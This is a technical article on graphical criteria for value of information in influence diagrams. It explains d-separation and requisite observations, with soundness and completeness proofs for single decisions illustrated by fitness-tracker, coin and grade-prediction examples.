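# Graphical criteria for the value of information: soundness, completeness and imperfect recall

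## Influence diagrams, value of information and materiality

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's choices, the uncertain quantities that bear on those choices and the rewards, and its arrows show what depends on what. Ronald Howard and his colleagues first defined these diagrams in the late 1970s (Poh and Horvitz, 2013, *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*), and for a long time people mainly used them to make better decisions. AI researchers have since used them to predict how a machine learning system will behave if it is good at maximising its objective (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021, *Agent Incentives*).

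Both uses raise the question of whether the agent would do better if it knew a particular fact before choosing. This can be calculated if all the probabilities are known. Often they aren't, but people can draw the arrows with some confidence, and sometimes the arrows alone are enough to show that knowing the fact would not help the agent. A rule for working this out from the arrows is called a graphical criterion.

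### Nodes and arrows

An influence diagram has decision, chance and utility nodes. A decision node is a variable that the agent sets, and a chance node is one that it doesn't, such as the weather or a coin flip. Utility nodes are numbers whose sum the agent wants to be high. Below, X is usually a chance node that the agent might observe, D a decision and U a utility.

If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. The descendants of D are the nodes one can reach from D by following arrows forwards. The graph is acyclic, meaning that following arrows forwards never leads back to the starting node. Utility nodes normally have no outgoing arrows.

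An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends, perhaps only probabilistically, on its parent. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the agent knows the parent's value when deciding. The parents of a decision D are therefore the agent's only observations at D. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this rule even to memory, so the agent remembers an earlier observation at a later decision only if there is an arrow from that observation to the later decision. Older work often assumed that agents never forget, and left those arrows implicit.

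*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a fitness tracker. A machine learning system recommends a calorie intake (the decision) to improve a user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It observes a step count, which activity influences, and an estimate of walking distance that another program computes from the step count. The arrows therefore run from activity to step count, from step count to estimated distance, from step count and estimated distance to the decision, and from activity and the decision to fitness.

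All of these arrows are causal. For example, intervening on activity would change the step count, but not vice versa. A diagram whose arrows are all causal is called a causal influence diagram. Everitt, Carey and colleagues need the causal reading for some of their other concepts, but the value of information only requires the arrows to represent the probabilistic dependences correctly.

### Graphs, models and policies

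The fitness graph contains no numbers. It doesn't specify how accurate the step count is or how much activity affects fitness. To define a specific decision problem, one has to add a model, which gives every node a finite set of possible values and gives each chance and utility node a probability distribution conditional on the values of its parents. Infinitely many models fit any one graph, and most of the theory depends on distinguishing the graph from its models.

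A model gives no distribution for the decision, because the agent chooses it. A decision rule for D assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each possible set of observations, and a policy is one decision rule for each decision in the diagram. Once the agent chooses a policy, every node has a distribution given its parents, and the product of these is a joint distribution over all the nodes. The expected utility of the policy is the average of U under that joint distribution.

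Take the simplest case, where the agent makes one decision D and observes only X. Write π(d | x) for the probability that the agent picks action d on seeing x. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \sum_x P(x) \sum_d \pi(d \mid x)\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid x, d].$$

The agent can maximise expected utility by picking, separately for each observation x, the action d with the highest expected utility given x. Randomising between actions never beats taking the best one, so we only need to check deterministic rules to find the maximum.

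### Value of information

Howard introduced the value of information in 1966, in a paper called *Information Value Theory*, well before he and his colleagues had influence diagrams to put it in. In the language of diagrams, one takes a model M and makes two versions of it, one with the information link from X to D and one without. Everything else stays as it was. The value of information of X for D is the difference between the best the agent can do in each:

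$$\mathrm{VoI}(X, D) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{M_{X \to D}}_\pi[U] \;-\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{M_{X \not\to D}}_\pi[U].$$

The two maximisations are separate, and the agent may use quite different policies in them. The second maximum is what an agent can achieve if it never had X and chooses its best policy without it. The definition does not cover an agent that learned to rely on X and then suddenly lost it, which might do terribly.

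The difference is never negative, because any policy available without the link is still available with it: the agent can ignore X. Poh and Horvitz prove this for one decision with no other observations by comparing two sums. With the link, the agent can choose the best action for each x, and it gets the utility of those actions averaged over x. This is always at least as large as the average utility it gets without the link, when it has to choose the same action for every x.

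Decision analysts often use the phrase slightly differently, to mean the most that the agent would pay to see X before choosing. Poh and Horvitz point out that this price generally equals the difference in expected utility only for a risk-neutral agent, one whose utility is just its money. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) also works with the difference between two diagrams and treats it as an approximation to the true value. The gap can be large. Suppose that an agent wins $100 for calling a fair coin correctly, and that its utility is the square root of its winnings. Seeing the coin raises its expected utility from 5 to 10, a difference of 5, but the agent would pay up to $75 to see it, because a certain $25 is as good to it as the gamble. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to $50. The distinction matters little here, because graphical criteria are only about whether the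 value is zero, and the price is above zero exactly when the difference in expected utility is, as long as the agent always prefers more money to less.

An observation with positive value of information is material. The term comes from *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 2016), which uses it for observations that affect the agent's choice and so improve its quality. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) calls an observation material if hiding it from the agent would lower the expected utility that the agent can attain. Materiality is a property of an observation in a particular model, so given only a graph, one can ask only whether the observation is material in some model on that graph.

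### The coin example

*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) illustrates these ideas with a coin flip. Let X be the result of a fair flip, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent sees X and then names an outcome D, and U is 1 if D equals X and 0 otherwise. The graph has arrows from X to D, from X to U, and from D to U. With the information link from X to D, there are four deterministic rules for choosing D.

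| Rule | D if X = 1 | D if X = 0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name what the coin shows | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always say heads | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always say tails | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Name the opposite | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best of these rules earns 1. Without the link, only the two constant rules are left, and both earn 0.5. Tossing a second coin to decide what to say also earns 0.5. So the value of information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and X is material.

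Other models on the same three arrows give different values of information. If the coin lands heads with probability p, an agent that cannot see it does best by always naming the more likely side, and the value of seeing it is 1 − max(p, 1 − p). This is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and zero for a two-headed coin. Information about utility is valuable only if it can change what the agent should do. Suppose the coin is fair but the payment is U = X + D. The coin affects how much the agent earns, and an agent that saw it could predict its earnings exactly. But D = 1 is the best action whichever way the coin lands, so the agent expects 1.5 with or without the observation, and the value of information is zero.

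If we delete the arrow from X to U, the coin can affect utility only through the decision, along the path X → D → U. In any model that fits this graph, the expected utility of an action d depends only on d, so the action that is best after heads is also best after tails. The agent can choose that action without looking at the coin. We can therefore tell from the graph alone that X is immaterial in every such model.

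Knowing this in advance can greatly reduce the number of rules to search. Here the number only falls from four to two. But an agent with a yes-or-no decision and five yes-or-no observations has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) deterministic rules to choose from, and discarding one worthless observation reduces that to 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

### Variables the agent does not observe

In the fitness example, the system cannot observe physical activity. To test whether observing it would help, one adds the missing link from activity to the decision and checks whether activity is material in the enlarged model. The rest of the model needs no adjustment, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues note. A new arrow into a chance node would require a new probability distribution there, but a decision has no distribution until the agent picks a policy.

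Value of information concerns whether an agent would do better if it could observe a variable, even if it can't. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Altitude still has positive value of information, because the pilot would fly better knowing it, but this doesn't help predict what the pilot will do.

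The test cannot be applied to descendants of the decision. Fitness depends partly on the recommended intake, so a link from fitness back to the recommendation would create a cycle, with the agent choosing its action based on that action's consequences. No order of events fits such a graph, so the value of information is undefined.

Poh and Horvitz describe a reformulation, due to Howard, that addresses a related question by splitting the descendant in two. The first part is a new chance variable that records what the outcome would be under each possible action. The second is the outcome itself, now a deterministic function of that variable and the action taken. The new variable does not depend on what the agent does, so the agent can observe it without creating a loop. In the fitness case, the system would be told how fit the user would become on each possible diet before choosing one.

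### d-separation

The argument about X → D → U relied on the coin carrying no further information about utility once the agent's action is known. Larger graphs have many paths from one variable to another, and d-separation is the standard test for whether information can pass along them. A path may follow arrows in either direction.

Suppose we know the values of a set of nodes Z. Whether Z blocks a path depends on how the arrows meet at each node W on the path.

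- In a chain, A → W → B, information flows through W unless W is in Z. Activity influences the step count, which influences the estimated distance. If one already knows the step count, the estimated distance has nothing to add about activity.
- In a fork, A ← W → B, the rule is the same. Step count and fitness are related because activity influences both, and knowing the activity level itself breaks that connection.
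- In a collider, A → W ← B, the rule is reversed. The path is blocked as long as neither W nor any descendant of W is in Z. Knowing W, or something downstream of it, opens the path.

A path is blocked if any node on it is blocked. Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them; otherwise, they are d-connected given Z.

A small example helps explain colliders, which people find odd. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let C be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The four combinations of A and B are equally likely.

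| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we don't know C, learning B leaves the probability that A = 1 at 1/2. Once we know that C = 1, only the two middle rows remain, and A is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If we then learn that B = 1, we can be certain that A = 0. B and C together determine A, although neither alone gives any information about it.

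Conditioning on a descendant of the collider has a similar but weaker effect. Let E be a report of C that is right 90% of the time. The probability that A = 1 is 0.1 given E = 1 and B = 1, compared with 0.5 given B = 1 alone.

Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1988 that if Z d-separates two variables, they are independent given Z in every model that fits the graph. If Z does not d-separate them, they are dependent given Z in at least one such model, but not necessarily in all of them. For example, A and B are d-connected in the chain A → W → B, but they are independent in a model where W does not depend on A.

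These theorems are about ordinary probabilistic graphs. An influence diagram becomes one once the agent fixes a policy, because D then has a distribution like any other node. So d-separation in an influence diagram guarantees independence under every policy. In the graph X → D → U, the only path from the coin X to the utility U is a chain through D, so conditioning on D blocks it. In the original coin game, X also has a direct arrow to U, which conditioning on other nodes cannot block.

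d-separation can also rank information without pricing it. Poh and Horvitz show that if one chance variable d-separates another from utility, and neither is a descendant of the decision, then the first is worth at least as much to observe as the second. Imagine the fitness system with no observations at all. Activity stands between the step count and fitness, so a look at the user's true activity would be worth at least as much as a look at the step count, however good or bad the tracker.

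### Sound and complete criteria

A graphical criterion takes a graph and an information link X → D, and either classifies X as worthless for D or does not. Soundness and completeness each rule out one of the two ways it can be wrong.

A criterion is sound if each observation it classes as worthless has zero value of information in *every* model that fits the graph. It is complete if each observation it does not class as worthless has positive value of information in *some* model that fits the graph. A rule that classes no observation as worthless is trivially sound, and a rule that classes every observation as worthless is trivially complete.

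Carey, Lee and Evans mention a simple criterion that is sound but not complete. If no directed path leads from D to U, then nothing the agent does at D affects its utility, so all of its observations there are worthless. The graph X → D → U shows that the criterion is incomplete. D leads to U, so the criterion does not class the coin X as worthless, although the coin has zero value in every model.

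Soundness and completeness need different kinds of proof. Soundness is a claim about infinitely many models, so it needs a general argument, and a single model in which an observation classified as worthless has positive value would refute it. Proving completeness requires, for each graph where the criterion does not classify the observation as worthless, at least one model in which the observation has positive value. The coin game is such a model for its graph, so no sound criterion could classify X as worthless there.

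A criterion that is both sound and complete cannot be improved on, because any two such criteria agree about every link. If two disagreed about a link, the soundness of one would imply that the link has zero value in every model, and the completeness of the other would imply that it has positive value in some model, which is impossible.

Even a sound and complete criterion cannot show that an observation has value in a particular problem. If the criterion does not class an observation as worthless, that means only that the observation has value in some problem with the same graph. For example, the game with U = X + D has the same graph as the coin game, but observing X has no value in it. For a single decision, a sound and complete criterion exists. It classes all observations as worthless except the requisite ones, which are those d-connected to a utility downstream of D given D and the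 agent's other observations.

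## Soundness with one decision: why d-separated observations have no value

Take a diagram with a single decision D. Its parents, written Pa(D), are everything the agent observes. Let **U**<sub>D</sub> be the set of utility nodes that are descendants of D. An observation X is nonrequisite if

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}_D \mid \{D\} \cup \mathrm{Pa}(D) \setminus \{X\},$$

where ⊥ stands for d-separation. So if we already know the agent's action and its other observations, X carries no further information about any utility that the action can affect. Lauritzen and Nilsson, in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, defined the test in this form in 2001.

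In the fitness-tracker diagram, the system observes the step count and the distance estimate. To test the estimate, we condition on the recommended intake and the step count. Apart from paths through the recommendation, the only path from the estimate to fitness goes back through the step count to activity, then to fitness. The step count blocks this path, so the estimate is nonrequisite. To test the step count, we condition on the recommended intake and the estimate. Neither blocks the path from the step count back through activity to fitness, so the step count is requisite. Activity has a direct arrow into fitness, so it would also be requisite if the system could observe it.

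### Why the test has this form

The test only counts utilities downstream of D because the agent can't affect the others. In the coin game that pays X + D, we can split the total into two utility nodes, a prize that depends only on the coin and a payment that depends only on the action. No action changes the prize, so seeing the coin has no value in any model on this graph. If the test counted the prize, it would classify the coin as requisite.

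We condition on D because the agent is comparing actions. In the graph X → D → U, where X is a coin flip, an agent that copies X makes its utility depend on X. That dependence comes from the agent's rule and gives the agent no reason to observe X. We therefore ask whether X is informative about U when we hold the action fixed. Conditioning on D opens the collider X → D ← O, where O is another observation, but we also condition on O, and this blocks the path at O.

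The conditioning set must exclude X. Including it would make every observation count as worthless, because learning X adds nothing if we already know it. The set includes the other observations because X is valuable only if it adds to them. For example, suppose that activity is high or low with equal probability, the step count indicates the right level 80% of the time, and the distance estimate agrees with the step count 90% of the time. Utility is 1 if the recommended intake suits the activity level and 0 otherwise.

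| What the system observes | Best expected utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Distance estimate | 0.74 |
| Step count | 0.8 |
| Step count and distance estimate | 0.8 |
| Activity | 1 |

The distance estimate is worth 0.24 to a system that sees nothing else, and zero to a system that already sees the step count.

### The proof

We need to show that a nonrequisite observation never has positive value, whatever the model. Let o be the values of the agent's observations other than X. Let S be the sum of the utilities downstream of D and R the sum of all the other utilities. The expected utility of a policy π is then

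$$\sum_{x,o} P(x,o) \sum_d \pi(d \mid x,o)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid x,o,d] + \mathbb{E}[R \mid x,o,d]\big).$$

The agent's observations are not descendants of D, so P(x, o) is the same under every policy.

Start with R. Given all the agent's observations, D is independent of everything that does not descend from it. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x,o,d] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x,o].$$

Since the probabilities π(d | x, o) add up to 1, this part of the sum comes to E[R] whatever rule the agent uses.

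Now take S. X is nonrequisite, so d-separation guarantees that it is independent of the downstream utilities given D and the other observations:

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid x,o,d] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid o,d].$$

Substituting both results, the expected utility of π becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \sum_{x,o} P(x,o) \sum_d \pi(d \mid x,o)\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid o,d].$$

For each o, let d\*(o) be an action that maximises E[S | o, d]. This action is a best choice whatever x is, and randomising between actions can't beat it, so the rule that always picks d\*(o) is optimal. The rule never uses X, so the agent can still follow it without the information link. The best attainable expected utility is therefore the same with and without the link, and the value of information is zero. The argument relies only on the graph, so it holds for every model with that graph.

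E[S | x, o, d] isn't defined for an action that the agent's rule never takes. Lauritzen and Nilsson close this small gap by computing these expectations under a rule that takes every action with equal probability. They also split the utilities as above. In *Understanding Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give a shorter proof in which expected *total* utility, for a given action and other observations, does not vary with X. This is wrong when a utility that the agent can't influence depends on X, as the coin prize does. Their conclusion still holds because such utilities never affect which action is best.

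The proof shows that some optimal rule ignores X, but other optimal rules may use it. If two actions are equally good, an agent could use X to choose between them and lose nothing. So we can infer from the graph that an optimal agent doesn't need to react to a nonrequisite observation, but not that it never will.

### Dropping several observations together

Suppose the test classifies two observations as nonrequisite. Each result depends on the agent still having the other observation, so it isn't obvious that the agent can do without both.

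In a particular model, two observations can each add nothing to the other even though the pair is valuable. Suppose two screens both display the exact step count. With the numbers above, an agent with both screens loses nothing if we remove either one, but loses 0.3 if we remove both. The graphical test doesn't lead to the mistake of removing both, because it classifies each screen as requisite. The step counter is now a hidden node with an arrow to each screen, so there is an open path from either screen through the counter and activity to fitness, even if we condition on the other screen.

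Graphs rule out this problem because d-separation has the *intersection property*. For disjoint sets of nodes, if X₁ is d-separated from **U**<sub>D</sub> given X₂ and Z, and X₂ is d-separated from **U**<sub>D</sub> given X₁ and Z, then X₁ and X₂ together are d-separated from **U**<sub>D</sub> given Z alone. Probabilistic independence does not always have this property, as in the example of the two screens.

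To see why, let N be the set of all nonrequisite observations, and suppose there were an open path from some member of N to a downstream utility, given D and the requisite observations. The part of this path from its last member of N to the utility contains no other members of N, so adding them to the conditioning set can't block it. The node where this part starts is then d-connected to the utility given D and all the other observations. That makes the node requisite, which contradicts its membership in N.

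We can repeat the soundness proof with the whole set N in place of X, so some optimal rule uses only the requisite observations, and we can delete all the nonrequisite links at once. Lauritzen and Nilsson call the result the minimal reduction of the diagram and prove that it is unique. With one decision, the remaining links are all still requisite, so one round of testing is enough. When there are several decisions, deleting a link can make other links nonrequisite.

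### Predicting students' grades

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict new students' grades. The decision D is the predicted grade, and the utility U is the accuracy of the prediction, which depends on the predicted and actual grades. The model observes each student's gender and high school. Everitt and colleagues assume that race influences which high school a student attends, that the school influences the quality of the student's education, that the quality of education influences the grade, and that gender has no effect on any of these.

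The only arrow out of gender is its information link, so every path from gender to accuracy goes first to the predicted grade. The predicted grade blocks the paths that continue forwards to accuracy, and high school blocks those that turn back through it. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. High school is requisite, because the path through education and the actual grade to accuracy is open. These results depend on the assumed arrows. If gender affected students' education directly, it would be requisite too.

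The model doesn't observe race. If we add a link from race to the predicted grade, race is nonrequisite, because high school blocks the only other path from it. Since the model already observes the school, observing race as well wouldn't improve its predictions. But this doesn't make the predictions independent of race, since race influences the school and the school influences the prediction. If the university hid the high school from the model, race could have value because it would carry the missing information about education, even though no directed path would lead from race to the prediction without the added link. So for people using the test to judge fairness, finding that race has no value of information doesn't show that it has no influence on the decision.

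### Tracing paths by hand

Listing every path gets tedious in a larger diagram. Everitt and colleagues describe a quicker procedure in *Understanding Agent Incentives* for a variable X that is not a descendant of D:

1. Mark D and all the agent's observations except X.
2. Follow arrows forwards from D to a utility node. If this is impossible, X has no value.
3. From that utility, go backwards along the arrows through unmarked nodes. At any unmarked node, you may turn and go forwards instead.
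4. While going forwards, continue through unmarked nodes. On reaching a marked node, turn and go backwards again.

X is d-connected to the utility if some route from X reaches it. If no route does, the next step is to check the other utilities downstream of D. A route moving against the arrows must stop when it reaches a marked node.

Turning forwards at an unmarked node corresponds to an open fork, and turning back at a marked node corresponds to an open collider. The procedure also handles an unknown collider with a known descendant, because the route can go down to the descendant, turn back, and come up to the collider's other parent.

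In the fitness diagram, we start at the recommended intake and go forwards to fitness, then back to activity, then forwards to the step count. When we test the distance estimate, the step count is marked, so we have to turn back there. The step count's only parent is activity, where we have just been, so we never reach the estimate.

Everitt and colleagues also consider a version that includes the tracker's firmware, which affects the step count, and the firmware's designer. Turning back at the step count now leads to the firmware. Knowing about the firmware could therefore be valuable even though it has no effect on fitness, because a system that knew the tracker overcounts could correct for it. If the system already observes the firmware, the firmware is marked and the route stops there, so learning about the designer adds nothing. Dirty gym clothes could also be worth observing, since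 they are a consequence of activity and we reach them by going forwards from it.

This procedure is a version of an algorithm from *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter 2013, first published in 1998), in which an imaginary ball bounces around the graph under similar rules. Shachter points out that whether the ball reaches a node depends on the other nodes along its route, not on whether the node itself is observed. So instead of unmarking each observation in turn, we can mark them all, run the ball once, and take the observations it reaches as the requisite ones. The running time is at most proportional to the size of the graph.

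In one of Shachter's examples, an agent must choose an action whose benefit depends on an unknown state of the world. The agent knows the design of an experiment, its result, and some past data that depends on the state. All three observations are requisite. The design matters because the result depends on both the design and the state, so the agent may need to know the design to interpret the result. But if the agent can observe the state directly, the state is the only requisite observation.

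Bayes-ball can also use the fact that a node is a deterministic function of its parents. Suppose an agent observes a price and a quantity, and its utility depends on the total cost, which is price times quantity. A smudged receipt for the total is useless to this agent, because it can calculate the total itself. Plain d-separation does not detect this, since the total is not observed and the path from receipt to total to utility is therefore open. Under Shachter's rules, a ball that reaches the total from one of its children cannot pass to another child, so the path is blocked. These rules can exclude more observations because fewer models fit a diagram in which some nodes must be deterministic.

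### Who proved soundness

Several people arrived at these results at about the same time, mostly because they wanted to solve influence diagrams faster. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998), in *A Note About Redundancy in Influence Diagrams*, observed that unnecessary arrows can increase computing time exponentially. They gave a graphical criterion for finding and removing these arrows, and showed that the smaller diagram still yields the optimal policy. Their criterion allows several decisions but only one utility node.

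Lauritzen and Nilsson removed that restriction without assuming that the agent remembers its past. They proved that if an observation is nonrequisite for a decision, then however the agent acts at its other decisions, some best rule for this decision ignores the observation. With a single decision, this is the theorem proved above.

Shachter proved that Bayes-ball correctly finds the observations that one might need to compute a probability, and extended the algorithm to decisions. With one decision, it gives the same answer as the test in this section if no nodes are known to be deterministic. With several, it can retain too much. *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2013; first published in 1999) gives a diagram in which Bayes-ball classifies an observation as requisite for an early decision, although the best choice there never depends on it. This happens because an observation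 can help to predict how much the agent will earn later without affecting what it should do now. In *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, Shachter accepted that the algorithm was conservative and gave a slower but more precise one. Keeping an unnecessary observation wastes computation but doesn't make the method unsound. None of these three soundness results establishes that every requisite observation has value in some model, which takes a separate proof.

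## Completeness with one decision: building a problem where the observation matters

An agent loses nothing by ignoring a nonrequisite observation, so the test is sound. It is also complete if every requisite observation has positive value in at least one model on the graph. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proved completeness for graphs with a single decision (Theorem 9). Let D be the decision and X any node that isn't a descendant of D, and add the link X → D if the agent doesn't already observe X. Then X has positive value of information in some model on the graph if and only if X is a requisite observation.

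The "only if" half is soundness. To prove the "if" half, we need to take any graph in which X is requisite and build a model where the agent does strictly better with X than without it.

### Dependence without value

If X is d-connected to U given D and the other observations, then U depends on X, given those variables, in at least one model. This dependence alone does not prove completeness, because an observation can depend on utility and still be worthless.

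One reason is that the distribution of utility can change while its average stays the same. Suppose the agent gets 1 after heads, and either 0 or 2 with equal probability after tails, whatever it does. The coin carries information about the payoff, but the expected payoff is 1 either way. In *Understanding Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give this reason for not relying on the completeness of d-separation. They need a difference in expected utility, which is a slightly stronger condition than dependence.

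Even a difference in expected utility isn't enough, because it may not change which action is best. Let F be a hidden state that is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and let X be a signal that matches F 80% of the time. The agent sees X and guesses F, and U is 1 if the guess D is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the signal is 0, the probability that the state is nevertheless 1 is

$$P(F = 1 \mid X = 0) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69.$$

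So the agent should still guess 1.

| What the agent sees | How often | Probability that F = 1 | Best guess | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
| X = 0 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| No signal | – | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |

The signal raises or lowers the agent's confidence, but the agent guesses 1 either way. Its expected utility, averaged over the two signals, is 0.9, the same as without the signal, so the value of information is zero.

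The signal remains worthless under small changes to the probabilities. If F is 1 with probability p and the signal has accuracy q, with both at least one half, then the value of the signal is q − p when q is larger than p, and zero otherwise. With p at 0.9, the signal is worthless until its accuracy passes 90%. By contrast, the signal and the state are independent only if q is exactly one half. In general, if we pick the probabilities for a d-connected graph at random, the variables will almost certainly be dependent, but the observation may well be worthless, so the proof needs a deliberately chosen model.

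### The control path and the info path

If X is requisite, then it is d-connected to some utility node U downstream of D, given D and the other observations. This gives us two paths. The control path is a directed path from D to U, along which the agent's action affects U. The info path connects X to U and is open given D and the other observations. These names come from Carey and colleagues, while *Understanding Agent Incentives* calls them the "frontdoor" and "backdoor supporting path".

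The control path only runs forwards, but the info path may change direction many times. Its general form is

$$X \dashleftarrow F_0 \dashrightarrow C_1 \dashleftarrow F_1 \dashrightarrow \cdots \dashrightarrow C_n \dashleftarrow F_n \dashrightarrow U,$$

where each dashed arrow stands for a directed path that may pass through other nodes. The F's are forks and the C's are colliders. X can itself be F₀, in which case the path leaves X forwards. If there are no colliders, then the path is just X ⇠ F₀ ⇢ U, or X ⇢ U.

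Because the path is open, the agent observes none of the forks, except for X if X is F₀. Each collider is either one of the agent's other observations or has a directed path to one. Call that observation Oᵢ. (If a collider leads to D only through X, we can go straight back up from X to that collider and continue from there, which gives a shorter info path on which it is no longer a collider.)

We now choose the model:

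- Each fork is a fair random bit, independent of the others.
- Each collider is the exclusive-or, written ⊕, of the two bits that reach it along the info path.
- The remaining nodes on the info path, the control path and the paths from colliders to observations copy the node before them.
- U is 1 if the bit arriving from D equals the bit arriving from the last fork, Fₙ, and 0 otherwise.
- Everything off these paths is constant, and any other utility is 0.

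The copying works because every node on these paths except D is a chance or utility node, so we can give it whatever distribution we like. With several decisions, this construction can fail because another decision may lie on one of the paths, and we can't force a decision to copy anything.

In this model, the agent's task is to work out Fₙ. It sees X, which equals F₀, and it sees O₁ to Oₙ, each of which is the exclusive-or of two neighbouring forks. When it combines all the O's, each fork in the middle appears twice and cancels, since a bit combined with itself gives 0:

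$$O_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus O_n = (F_0 \oplus F_1) \oplus (F_1 \oplus F_2) \oplus \cdots \oplus (F_{n-1} \oplus F_n) = F_0 \oplus F_n.$$

Combining this with X leaves Fₙ, so the rule D = X ⊕ O₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Oₙ always matches the last fork and earns 1.

Without X, the agent's observations stay the same if every fork flips, with each 0 becoming a 1 and each 1 a 0. This is because both inputs of every collider flip, which leaves the collider's value unchanged. The original pattern and its opposite are equally likely, so whatever the agent sees, Fₙ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and every rule earns 0.5. The value of information is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which completes the proof for graphs where the paths don't overlap.

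The control path sometimes meets the info path before U, but only on the info path's last stretch, from Fₙ to U. Every earlier node on the info path is either X or leads to something the agent observes before deciding, so a descendant of D there would create a cycle. If the paths meet before U, Everitt and colleagues compare the two bits at the first shared node and have the nodes after it copy the result to U.

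Paths from two different colliders to the agent's observations can also cross. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues reroute the info path through the crossing point, which replaces two colliders with one. Because the number of colliders falls each time, repeating this step eventually removes every crossing. In the 2019 proof, a shared observation instead carries a separate value for each collider.

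### An example without a collider

In the fitness-tracker diagram, the step count is requisite. The info path is step count ← activity → fitness, and the control path is the arrow from the recommended intake to fitness. Activity F is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the step count X copies it, and fitness U is 1 if the recommended intake D matches F.

The system also observes the distance estimate, which is on neither path, so the model sets it to a constant, such as zero. If the estimate copied the step count instead, the system could read the activity level from the estimate, and observing the step count would have no value. A constant estimate still fits the graph, because an arrow allows one node to depend on another without requiring it.

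| F | X | U if D = X | U if D = 0 | U if D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the step count, the system can use only the two constant rules or mixtures of them, so it earns 0.5. This is the coin game again, with activity as a hidden coin and the step count as a perfect report of it.

### An example with one collider

In the diagram that includes the tracker's firmware, the system doesn't observe the firmware version, so to apply the theorem we add a link from it to the decision. The info path is then firmware → step count ← activity → fitness, with a collider at the step count, which the system observes. Let X now be the firmware version, O the step count and F the activity level. X and F are independent fair bits, and O = X ⊕ F, so version 0 reports activity correctly and version 1 swaps high and low.

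| X | F | O = X ⊕ F | U if D = X ⊕ O | U if D = O | U if D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the system knows the firmware version, it can undo the swap and always recommend the right intake. If it doesn't, a step count of 0 could come from the first or last row, and a step count of 1 from either of the middle two. In both cases, activity could be 0 or 1, so trusting the count is right half the time. Always saying 1, or saying the opposite of the count, does no better.

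van Merwijk and colleagues describe an agent without X as unable to decrypt the last fork, and the comparison with encryption is a good one. The step count is a message about activity and the firmware version is the key. The key is worthless alone too, because the firmware version is independent of activity. This is why the proof uses exclusive-or and not some milder kind of dependence. If the step count leaked a little about activity without the key, we would have to check that the leak wasn't enough for the agent to pick the right action anyway, as it was in the weak-signal example.

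Everitt and colleagues write the same model with −1 and 1 instead of bits, products instead of exclusive-or, and a utility equal to D times the last fork. An agent that observes X earns 1 and an agent that doesn't earns 0, so the value of information is 1. The 2021 version also lets variables take the value 0, because they derive Theorem 9 from a more general result about variables that influence the agent's observations. Setting such a variable to 0 erases the signal that passes through it.

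The size of the gap is arbitrary. If we multiply the utility by 1,000, the firmware version is worth 500 instead of 0.5, and if we multiply the utility by zero, the firmware version is worth nothing. So when an observation is requisite, the graph puts no upper limit on its value and doesn't rule out zero.

The model also doesn't have to be realistic. An engineer who knows that no firmware swaps high and low readings can't conclude from this example that the system would benefit from knowing the version. They would have to calculate the value with realistic probabilities or look for a criterion that uses what they know, as Shachter's does when some nodes are deterministic. Theorem 9 shows only that no sound criterion based on the arrows alone can exclude more observations.

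### Nielsen and Jensen's earlier attempt

In 1999, Nielsen and Jensen claimed a complete criterion for diagrams with any number of decisions. They call a variable required for D if, in some model, the optimal rule for D depends on it. One of their rules is that X is required if it is d-connected to a relevant utility given pred(D), their name for everything the agent knows when it makes the decision. Everitt and colleagues found two faults in this, both of which arise even with a single decision.

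The first is the conditioning set. Since pred(D) includes X itself, the rule, taken literally, would never classify any observation as required, not even the high school in the example of predicting students' grades, so it isn't sound. The set also leaves out D. This looks like a slip of notation, since Nielsen and Jensen plainly think some observations are required, and the probability formula next to the rule does condition on D. Replacing pred(D) with D and the observations other than X corrects the set.

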